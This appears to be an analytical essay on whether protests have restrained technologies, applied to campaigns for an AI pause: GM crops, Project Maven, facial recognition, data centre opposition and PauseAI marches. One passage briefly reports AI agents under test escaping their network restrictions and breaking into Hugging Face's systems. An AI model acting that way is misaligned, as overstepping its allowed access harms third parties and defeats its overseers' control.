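Some technologies fail for reasons that have little to do with opposition to them. In the 1960s the American government began paying Boeing to develop the 2707, a supersonic airliner. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it, and in 1971 the Senate cut off the money after the government had spent more than $1 billion.

Harrison left this case out of his main list because the plane also faced severe technical problems and rapidly rising costs. The history of Concorde, its European rival, supports his decision. Britain and France built Concorde despite complaints about noise, but airlines other than their national carriers didn't want to buy it, so Boeing's plane might well have failed even if nobody had objected.

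### Harrison's lessons for an AI pause

Harrison was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argues in *The Coming Wave* that powerful technologies almost always spread. Suleyman's examples are mostly general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity. Harrison points out that a technology can be held back for a long time before it spreads, as printing was in the Ottoman Empire until 1727. He also thinks AI should be compared with technologies that were likewise backed by a few rich companies and governments worried about their rivals.

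For each case he estimated how much difference protest had made:

influence of protest = chance of the outcome with protests − chance without them

| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe halts GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
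| American–Soviet treaties that followed | 5–15 |

SCoPEx was meant to study a way of cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. CFCs, which were chemicals used in aerosols and refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer. The ranges are less scientific than they look, because they express Harrison's own uncertainty about the difference protest made, as he confirmed in a comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism*. He spent only two to four hours on most cases, and he disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

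He looked for technologies that somebody had restrained, so his list can show that protest sometimes works but not how often. For example, it leaves out France's nuclear programme, which went ahead despite protests.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised another difficulty in the comments. He more or less supports nuclear power, GM crops and research on cooling the planet, so he at first found it odd to learn from their opponents. He decided that campaigners could copy the tactics without sharing the goals. That seems right, but it also means a successful protest is no evidence that the technology was dangerous.

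Harrison preferred GM crops as a comparison for AI because Europe stopped them without a disaster like Chernobyl. He was somewhat encouraged that small protests had drawn attention and that campaigners had beaten a rich industry. He thought AI protesters should copy the GM campaigners' anger at particular companies (one slogan was "Monsatan") and talk less about percentages. But he concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because AI protesters had no allies in power comparable to Europe's Green parties. He also expected consumer pressure to achieve little, because AI developers weren't working for short-term profit, many of their models were free, and AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover.

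One part of the comparison is out of date. In 2023 Harrison doubted that AI companies were outspending the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, and he put Anthropic's value at about $5 billion. He warned that the balance could change. Anthropic is now worth many times as much, so it can afford far more lobbying.

Harrison's answer to one objection is more convincing. People get far more from chatbots than they got from GM soya, so they might resent a pause. He replies that they would keep the models they already use. But people may also want what future models could do for them, and Harrison himself notes that the public was much friendlier to genetic engineering when it was used in medicine.

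The analogy with GM crops is weakest on geography. When France banned a GM crop, it kept the crop out of French fields, which was most of what French campaigners wanted. A French ban on training frontier AI would not stop a company from training a model in San Francisco. Europe never stopped GM crops from spreading elsewhere, and a similar result would be nearly useless against a technology that could kill people in every country. Harrison recognizes this and says GM crops are informative mainly about a temporary pause by the United States alone, which he thinks is possible because of its control over advanced chips. But the campaign against GM crops failed in the United States.

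### Conditions that helped

Visible harm greatly helped the campaign against nuclear tests, because parents could understand a report about radioactive milk. But Europeans campaigned successfully against GM food even though nobody had shown that it was making them ill. Visible harm doesn't guarantee success either, since France kept its reactors after Chernobyl. It can also lead a campaign to focus on the wrong problem, as when the test ban removed the fallout but left the bombs. If the public is angriest about AI's effects on jobs or children, a government could respond to those complaints and still let companies keep training more powerful systems.

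Substitutes made it easier to give in to protesters. Supermarkets could buy conventional soya, and electricity companies could burn coal or gas. The chemical company DuPont supported an international treaty on CFCs once it realised it could profit from selling replacements. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, so a company or government that paused alone would have nothing to use in its place.

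Splits among powerful people were the best predictor in Kolb's study, but it matters which people are split. In a volume of case studies that he cites, scientists disagreed strongly about nuclear power in every country covered. The extent of disagreement among politicians varied between countries, and this variation was associated with different results. AI protesters often point to the famous researchers who share their fears. The nuclear evidence suggests it would help them more if a major party made a pause part of its programme, or if enough of its leaders broke ranks, as Austria's conservatives did.

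Protesters also needed a stage at which they could block the project. A reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction, and opponents can sue at each step. Courts suited the anti-nuclear movement because, as Kolb points out, it wanted to prevent something from being built and didn't need judges to design a new policy. SCoPEx was even easier to block. In 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, wrote a letter opposing a test flight in northern Sweden, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold.

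Data centres need land, permits and electricity, so opponents can delay them much as they delayed nuclear reactors. But a company that loses a site can often build somewhere else, or train its next model on the computers it already has. Many delayed reactors were cancelled because demand for electricity turned out to be lower than expected. For delays to have a lasting effect on AI, demand would similarly have to fall short of investors' expectations, or governments would have to use the extra time to agree on rules.

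## Has protest changed how computing and AI are used?

Opponents of a nuclear reactor could fight over its site, but most uses of AI have no such site, so campaigners have looked for other ways to apply pressure. Google's employees used their leverage as workers, civil liberties groups went to city councils, and opponents of autonomous weapons went to the United Nations. The campaign against data centres most resembles the old fights over reactors, and it is now by far the largest of the four.

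### Google staff and Project Maven

News broke in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also stopped bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract that October, according to Belfield (2020) in *Activism by the AI Community*.

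Google also published AI principles in June, which listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance among the "AI applications we will not pursue". This promise set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*.

Belfield attributes the employees' success to their bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if there is no agreement while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. AI specialists were scarce. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that there weren't enough researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

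Google's executives had told staff that the Maven contract was worth about $9 million. Thirty specialists earning $400,000 a year cost a company $12 million annually, and it presumably values their work at more than that. Losing a few dozen of them could therefore have cost Google more than it earned from Maven. In Luders's terms, the disruption cost was high and the concession cost was low, although Google also gave up the chance of bigger military contracts later. Marchers outside an AI company's office can't threaten a similar loss, because the company doesn't depend on their work.

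Google's employees got the company to stop working on Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. One was Palantir, whose Maven contract the Pentagon enlarged in 2025 to a maximum of nearly $1.3 billion.

The pledge didn't last either. In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported that a spokesperson pointed them to a blog post in which the company argued that democracies should lead in AI development. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new principles were vague enough to allow work on weapons and surveillance.

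By then Google had become much less tolerant of dissent. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Belfield had warned that employees would lose power if the supply of talent outgrew demand, or if a larger workforce became less united. A surplus of talent can't be the whole explanation, since AI companies were offering top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. More likely, military work had become more valuable to Google, and fewer of the employees who were hardest to replace were willing to leave over it.

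The same scarcity gives the July 2026 employees' petition on pacing AI some weight, but a company would give up far more by pausing than Google did by dropping one small contract.

### Facial recognition

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, the first large American city to do so. Oakland followed within months, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, did so in 2020. The campaigners were mostly civil liberties groups lobbying city councils, which could tell their own police what not to use. They also had strong evidence of harm from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

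Companies were harder to influence. In 2018, civil liberties groups and some Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling its facial recognition software to police, and Amazon refused. The George Floyd protests began in late May 2020. On 8 June, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress regulated it.

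That timing makes the protests the most likely trigger. But facial recognition was not the marchers' main grievance, and the companies could respond quickly because campaigners had spent two years telling them what to concede. The companies also gave up little, since none of the three depended on police customers. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI continued to sell facial recognition to the police.

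| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban, 2019 | Still in force in 2024 |
| New Orleans's ban, 2020 | Council allowed use for violent crimes in 2022 |
| Virginia's near-ban for local police, 2021 | Legislature replaced it with looser rules in 2022 |
| IBM's withdrawal, 2020 | IBM took a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon's moratorium, 2020 | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
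| Microsoft's moratorium, 2020 | Extended to police use of its OpenAI service in 2024 |

New Orleans and Virginia relaxed their bans on police use of facial recognition after a rise in violent crime, when politicians had more to fear from looking soft on crime than from angering civil liberties groups. Police can get around even the bans that survived. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police in San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises have held up better than Google's pledge on weapons, possibly because the companies have given up so little to keep them.

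### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

A coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to seek an international ban on weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human decision. The campaign now asks for a treaty that would forbid some autonomous weapons, including any designed to target people, and require meaningful human control over the rest.

The campaign quickly got its subject onto the diplomatic agenda. Before the end of 2013, governments had agreed to discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the agreement they had used to ban blinding lasers. Belfield gives much of the credit to AI researchers, who briefed diplomats, made a viral film and organised open letters, including one signed by about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers.

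Progress since then has been slow. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty, and Russia has been especially obstructive. In 2019 they agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The campaign has also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, though such resolutions aren't binding. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution urging progress towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

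The campaign therefore entered 2026 without a treaty, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set that year as his deadline for one. Governments had scheduled two rounds of expert talks in Geneva, for March and late summer, and a review conference of the whole convention in November. The experts were only to draft elements of a possible agreement. Even if they fully succeeded, governments would still have to negotiate the treaty itself, and the United States and Russia could still refuse.

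Supporters of a ban could try to bypass them, as governments that had lost patience with consensus did when they wrote the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster bomb treaty of 2008 outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. An AI pause would face both problems, since the leading powers would need to join and then stay in when they felt threatened.

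A much smaller protest got a much faster response in April 2018, when about 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons, though it may never have planned to. Like Google's staff, the researchers could withhold their own cooperation.

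### Data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that run websites, video streaming and AI. Their neighbours mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Over one weekend in July 2026, opponents held 142 protests in 42 US states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). A poll that August found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas they had been roughly evenly split a year earlier.

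Several organisations try to count the data centre projects that opponents have stopped. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the research firm 10a Labs, counts projects that were blocked or delayed. It found at least 48 in 2025 (Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, 2026) and at least 75 in the first three months of 2026 (Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, 2026). Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations. It found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023 (Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). A third tracker, Relae, counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier (McLaren's *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

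| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not published | $260 billion |
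| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The best count for the first half of 2026 is therefore about 120 projects worth $198 billion, or somewhat fewer if opponents delayed the same project in both quarters. The figures for cancellations are less certain. Heatmap put about $130 billion of its total in the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap thinks its total is too low because developers disclose their planned investment for only about 60% of projects. But developers sometimes propose more sites than they mean to build, so some of the cancelled investment might never have been spent.

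Opposition also wasn't always the reason a project failed. Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects through denials or zoning bans, so the cause in those cases is fairly clear. Developers withdrew the other five and may have had other problems too. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside community opposition as causes of delay.

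### Moratoria and ballots

In July 2026, New York became the first state to stop new large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for up to a year. The state gave up fairly little, because the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere, as WTOP News' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) noted. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. By July, lawmakers in 14 states besides New York had considered bans or delays. Six of those bills had failed, according to S&P Global (2026). By October, Random Lengths News also listed a state moratorium in Texas.

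Opponents of data centres have done better locally. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these measures fell well short of a ban. Some applied only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days.

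Campaigners in Ohio want a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. They had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000 valid ones, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

### Why neighbours have a veto

A data centre developer usually needs a zoning change or a permit to build, so local officials can stop a project by doing nothing. Those officials answer to a small number of voters. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents needed 212 valid signatures to put a limit on data centres on the ballot. They got 229, and more than 76% of voters then supported the limit, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. A march in London in February 2026 drew more people than signed that petition, but the marchers gained no formal power over the companies they marched past.

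Training a frontier model doesn't require a planning hearing. American developers need no licence to begin, and the European Union requires developers to notify regulators about the largest models but not to get permission. A training run uses computers the company already owns or rents. Neighbours can't see it, and the company can move it to another building.

Residents can also lose their veto by acting too late. State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, so a later vote may not stop them. Fortune reported that construction began in Saline, Michigan, weeks after residents voted against a data centre. The veto also doesn't extend to how the computers are used. A developer may satisfy the neighbours by paying for its own power lines and keeping the noise down, and still be free to train any AI model there.

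### Less computing, or computing somewhere else?

So far the industry has kept growing. American data centre capacity under construction rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, told CNA that developers were likely to move projects rather than abandon them.

Growth doesn't prove that opposition had no effect, since the industry might have grown even faster without it. What matters is how much of the cancelled capacity reappears, and when:

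capacity missing on a given date = capacity cancelled × (1 − share rebuilt elsewhere by then)

The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. If developers replaced 20% of that within a year and 80% within three, about 3.8 gigawatts would be missing after one year and 0.9 after three. The remaining gap would be less than 1% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need in 2035. The replacement rates are invented, but the example shows how opponents could cause a real delay and still have little lasting effect.

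The actual rate depends on what is scarcest. If it is transformers or turbines, cancelling one project frees the equipment for another, and total capacity hardly changes. If it is sites with both permission and power, each cancellation reduces the total more. There are signs that such sites are scarce. Only 1.4% of capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and customers had already leased 80.4% of what was under construction, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Moving projects elsewhere will also get harder if more towns adopt limits, and opposition groups now exist in every state except Hawaii.

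Even a real shortage of computing power might not slow frontier training much. A company can serve fewer customers, or charge them more, and keep its best chips for the next model. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect existing data centres to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build, which would favour the companies that already have the most.

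## What have the AI safety protests achieved so far?

Groups that protest against the dangers of frontier AI can't name a training run that a company abandoned because of them, whereas opponents of data centres can list the projects they have stopped. The AI groups' strongest claims are that their crowds have grown, that Google DeepMind changed how it treated government testers, and that some chief executives have made statements resembling the protesters' demands.

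### The marches, 2023 to 2026

The early protests were small. Campaigners called demonstrations in seven cities for 21 October 2023 and advertised them on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. On 13 May 2024, a week before an international AI summit in Seoul, about 20 people protested outside Britain's technology ministry, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). PauseAI claimed that this round included protests in 14 cities in 12 countries. *Joseph Miller's quick takes* announced another round for February 2025, just before a summit in Paris.

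The table shows the main lawful protests, with organisers' own counts in a separate column from those in news reports.

| Date | Place | Main demand | Organisers' count | Reporters' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco, London and five other cities | A pause | – | – |
| 13 May 2024 | London and other cities | That leaders at the Seoul summit face the risks | 14 cities | About 20 in London |
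| February 2025 | London, New York, Paris, Stockholm and others | That the Paris summit focus on safety | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | London | That Google keep its safety promises | – | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London | That chief executives publicly back a pause | Over 300 on the march; 500 over the whole day | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | A conditional pause | Nearly 200 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
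| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | A conditional pause | – | Over 200, or about 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | A pause and a global treaty | – | About two dozen, or "dozens" |
| 20 October 2026 | American campuses and public buildings | A freeze until the public has a say and a stake | More than 50 sites planned | Dozens at one New York campus |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco and about 20 cities | A US–China treaty against superintelligence | About 100 in Paris | About 150 in San Francisco |
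| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco, with a separate protest in New York | A ban on RSI | – | Over 100 in San Francisco |
| Late November 2026 | London | A pause | – | "Hundreds" |

Reports disagree about the size of the July march. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. The Chronicle's figure is probably safer because the paper interviewed people on the march. Estimates of the February march in London differed much more. The organisers counted a little over 300 people, but in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer wrote that she had marched with "thousands of other people". Her estimate is probably far too high, since organisers seldom undercount their own marches.

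PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. If 300 people came in February, that rate predicts this turnout nine months later:

300 × 2^(9 ÷ 7) ≈ 730

Yeni Şafak reported only that "hundreds" marched in late November, which could mean 730 people or 300. The February crowd is also a doubtful baseline, because PauseAI UK shared it with Pull the Plug. PauseAI UK says the two groups had equal numbers, but one marcher guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. On those estimates, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 of the 300. That is still more than the few dozen at its protest the previous summer, but much of the apparent growth came from joining with another group.

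The San Francisco marches haven't grown steadily. November's crowd was smaller than July's and probably no bigger than March's. September's turnout is the most surprising, because nine days earlier Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that made news around the world. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen. It was a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* described "dozens" marching on to City Hall to ask for a local AI state of emergency, but the turnout was still low after such helpful news.

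The number of cities may be a better sign of growth. On 14 November, Stop the AI Race and its allies held rallies in about 20 cities, so the 150 people in San Francisco were only part of the total, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Five days later, more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic as its shares began trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. A hunger striker later stationed himself there and was on his tenth day by 2 December, according to Pho (2026), *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

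The student walkout of 20 October was the most widespread protest, but its size is the hardest to establish. Protos reported that Irreplaceable was recruiting organisers for walkouts at more than 100 colleges. By the day of the walkout, the group was talking about more than 50 campuses, according to Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*. The only turnout figure in the table, from News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026), is for the State University of New York's campus at Purchase.

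Students also walked out for different reasons. At Florida A&M University, students were worried about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, one organiser talked about cheating, jobs and the climate, and another wanted a statewide moratorium on data centres.

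### The campaign over Google DeepMind's safety promises

PauseAI UK can trace one campaign from a protest to a company's later action. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises to assess their most capable models for severe risks and to be open about how they did so. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the model's safety information only weeks later. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* records that PauseAI considered this a broken promise and protested against Google DeepMind.

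In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, which 63 British politicians signed. Press coverage of the letter revealed that Google hadn't let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it. Google said it was keeping its commitments. A few months later it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was at least partly responsible.

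The order of events fits that claim, and early testing is close to what the letter was about. But there is only one release before the letter and one after it. Google may have treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as an exception, or the institute may have pressed for access itself, as a testing body naturally would. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Google would have given early access to Gemini 3 Pro anyway, and the letter raised it to 80%. Then, given that the institute did get access, the chance that the letter made the difference is:

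(80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%

Both starting figures are invented, and someone who thinks Google didn't intend to give access would get a much higher answer. A record of when Google and the institute agreed on access would be more useful than any such estimate, because the letter can't have caused an agreement made before August.

The street protest's contribution is even harder to judge. The signatures of 63 politicians probably mattered more to Google than a few dozen people outside its office, and PauseAI UK might have collected them without a protest. ControlAI doesn't hold demonstrations, yet it claims the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. Some of the politicians who signed PauseAI UK's letter may already have heard the argument from ControlAI's lobbyists. But the protest may have given PauseAI UK a story to tell politicians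 and journalists, in line with Lipsky's view that protest could bring in more powerful people.

Some of the signatories spoke about AI safety in a December 2025 debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without passing laws. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. That is real access for a small group, but it hadn't produced legislation two months later, when PauseAI (2026) complained that the government hadn't even opened a consultation on a new law.

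Google also gave up very little. Letting government testers see a model early may cause a company some delay and embarrassment, but the company can keep training its next model. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was low. That makes it more believable that a letter was enough, but it also makes the result less encouraging for anyone who wants Google to pause.

### What company heads have said about pausing

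The answer that protesters quote most often came from Hassabis in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause and he replied, "I think so". Stop the AI Race held its first march two months later, so its marches can't explain his answer. Michaël Trazzi's hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025 could have influenced him, but UnHerd reported that the company didn't respond to it at the time.

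If anything, Hassabis influenced the protesters. In its press release for the February march, PauseAI said that he already supported a pause in principle, and it asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. This was sensible, because it is easier to ask a chief executive to match a rival than to go first. But his "I think so" in an interview is much weaker than a public commitment, and it came without details of which companies would have to join or who would check that they had stopped.

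Financial Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still hadn't replied directly to the demand by the time of the July march. The companies' language then changed within a week in September, in statements collected in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI named losing "control of the future to AI" as one of two ways that progress could go very badly.

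Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

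Evaluators could be valuable, especially if a pause ever requires inspectors who know how AI labs work, but they don't stop training runs. Amodei's second step, supporting coordination, comes closest to what Stop the AI Race wants, which is a promise to stop if rivals stop. After six months of marches, three chief executives had made encouraging statements, but none had made the commitment the group asked for.

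The closest match to the protesters' wider aims came from Congress. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Introducing a bill is far from passing one, and by then the two politicians had plenty of reasons to act besides the protests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation

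In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around restrictions on their network access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The break-in gave people who warned about loss of control an actual incident to cite, after they had previously had to rely mainly on theory and laboratory tests.

Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He wrote in his announcement that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, researchers had made such warnings for years, but the warnings had never frightened so many people so quickly. Amodei published his essay four days later and said he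 agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

That remark, along with the timing, makes Coxon a much more likely trigger for the September statements than the marches. But the break-in had already alarmed people, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the July petition on pacing AI. Amodei may also have started drafting his essay before Coxon resigned, since it set out a programme as well as a reaction.

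Protesters could reply that they had made the companies more likely to respond, as campaigners against facial recognition did before companies gave way in 2020. The marchers may have made "slow down" a familiar request by September. However, Amodei and Altman didn't promise the conditional pause that the marchers had been asking for, which would have been the obvious concession if the marches had shaped their response.

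Coxon's resignation was a form of protest, and Lohmann's theory helps explain why it had more effect than a march. He left before he acquired his shares in Anthropic, two months before the company's stock market debut made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama (2026). An employee who knows the technology and gives up a fortune to warn about it sends a more convincing signal than a few hundred strangers who each give up an afternoon to march.

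Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which weakened the signal. At Stanford University on 9 November he called the shares "blood money" but hesitated to part with them, and people mocked him online for it. A few days later he pledged all the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

Some supporters of faster AI development think Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They point to the AI safety groups that promoted his statement, some of which have funders with ties to effective altruism. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and members of the effective altruism community for advice. The groups could have promoted his statement without having planned his resignation. The critics' suspicion about motives is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that "the companies are the problem".

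By 19 November Coxon was speaking at the rally outside Anthropic. He told AFP that AI had become a political problem and that only political action would slow the companies down. His support is useful to the protesters because he knows the companies well, though he has no special expertise in what influences governments. David Krueger, whose nonprofit Evitable warns about AI risk, doubted that the rally would sway Anthropic's staff.

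### Where new volunteers come from

PauseAI's recruitment figures offer a way to compare the effects of events and marches. The figures come from a Guardian report, which Formosa Deportiva reproduced and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits.

| Period in 2026 | Volunteer sign-ups per week |
|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face incident | About 50 |
| After it | About 100 |
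| Week of Coxon's warning | 681 |

The first figure is inferred from the Guardian's statement that sign-ups had doubled to about 100. There were nearly seven times as many sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning as after the break-in, and almost 14 times as many as before it.

PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have brought in some of the new volunteers. But even if each protest recruited 50 people, a generous guess given that the whole group had recently been gaining about 50 a week, subtracting those 150 and the usual 100 from 681 leaves 431 people. Coxon's warning is the obvious explanation for them.

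For a better test, PauseAI could compare these figures with its records from weeks when it held a march and nothing alarming happened. If sign-ups jumped after the London march in February, when the news was mostly about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, then marches recruit people too. If sign-ups stayed near their usual level, marches mainly give existing supporters something to do.

PauseAI UK expects progress in AI to bring in more members than its own publicity, and it sees its job as organising people who are already worried so that they can act together. Campaigns against GM crops followed a similar pattern, making little headway until the scare over mad cow disease. In *Go Mobilize*, Harrison wondered in 2023 whether AI would have similar "trigger events". The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation look like two of them.

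On this view, protest groups should be judged on what they do with their recruits, and it would be unfair to dismiss them because they didn't cause the events that helped them. The Guardian interviewed Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before the summer's news alarmed her. By early October she was filming two other members of Pull the Plug as they disrupted a technology industry dinner in London.

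There is little sign so far that September's recruits have had any wider effect. Turnout in San Francisco two months later was lower than in July, although many of PauseAI's volunteers live elsewhere. Signing up takes a minute, and Gethin and Pons found that the attention protests create usually fades within weeks. Attention from alarming news may fade as quickly. If PauseAI can report in the spring how many of the 681 recruits have attended a meeting or written to a legislator, that figure will be a better measure of its strength than the number who signed up.

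### Has public opinion moved?

Americans have turned sharply against having data centres near their homes, but their opposition is as much about buildings, electricity and noise as about the dangers of frontier AI.

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans a broader question for longer: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its latest results are in the 2025 report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*.

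| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Nearly all the increase came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the protests were just beginning. Concern then stayed level for two years while PauseAI spread to new countries, so the small protests of that period didn't noticeably raise concern across the United States. Pew's figures end before the first march of more than a few dozen people, so they can't show whether the marches of 2026 raised concern.

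In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), David Green, an organiser of the October walkout, took growing concern in the polls as a sign that politicians should listen. They might not, because someone can tell a pollster that AI worries her and still vote on the cost of living. Politicians have more to fear when AI is salient, meaning that people name it, unprompted, as one of the most important problems facing the country.

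People's specific worries about AI also matter. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. When Joseph Miller handed out leaflets in Brixton, in south London, he found people unusually eager to talk, but many of them brought up schoolchildren's thinking skills or sloppy work at the office. Young people mentioned AI "killing everyone" more often than older people did. People who are willing to stop for a leaflet aren't a representative sample of the public.

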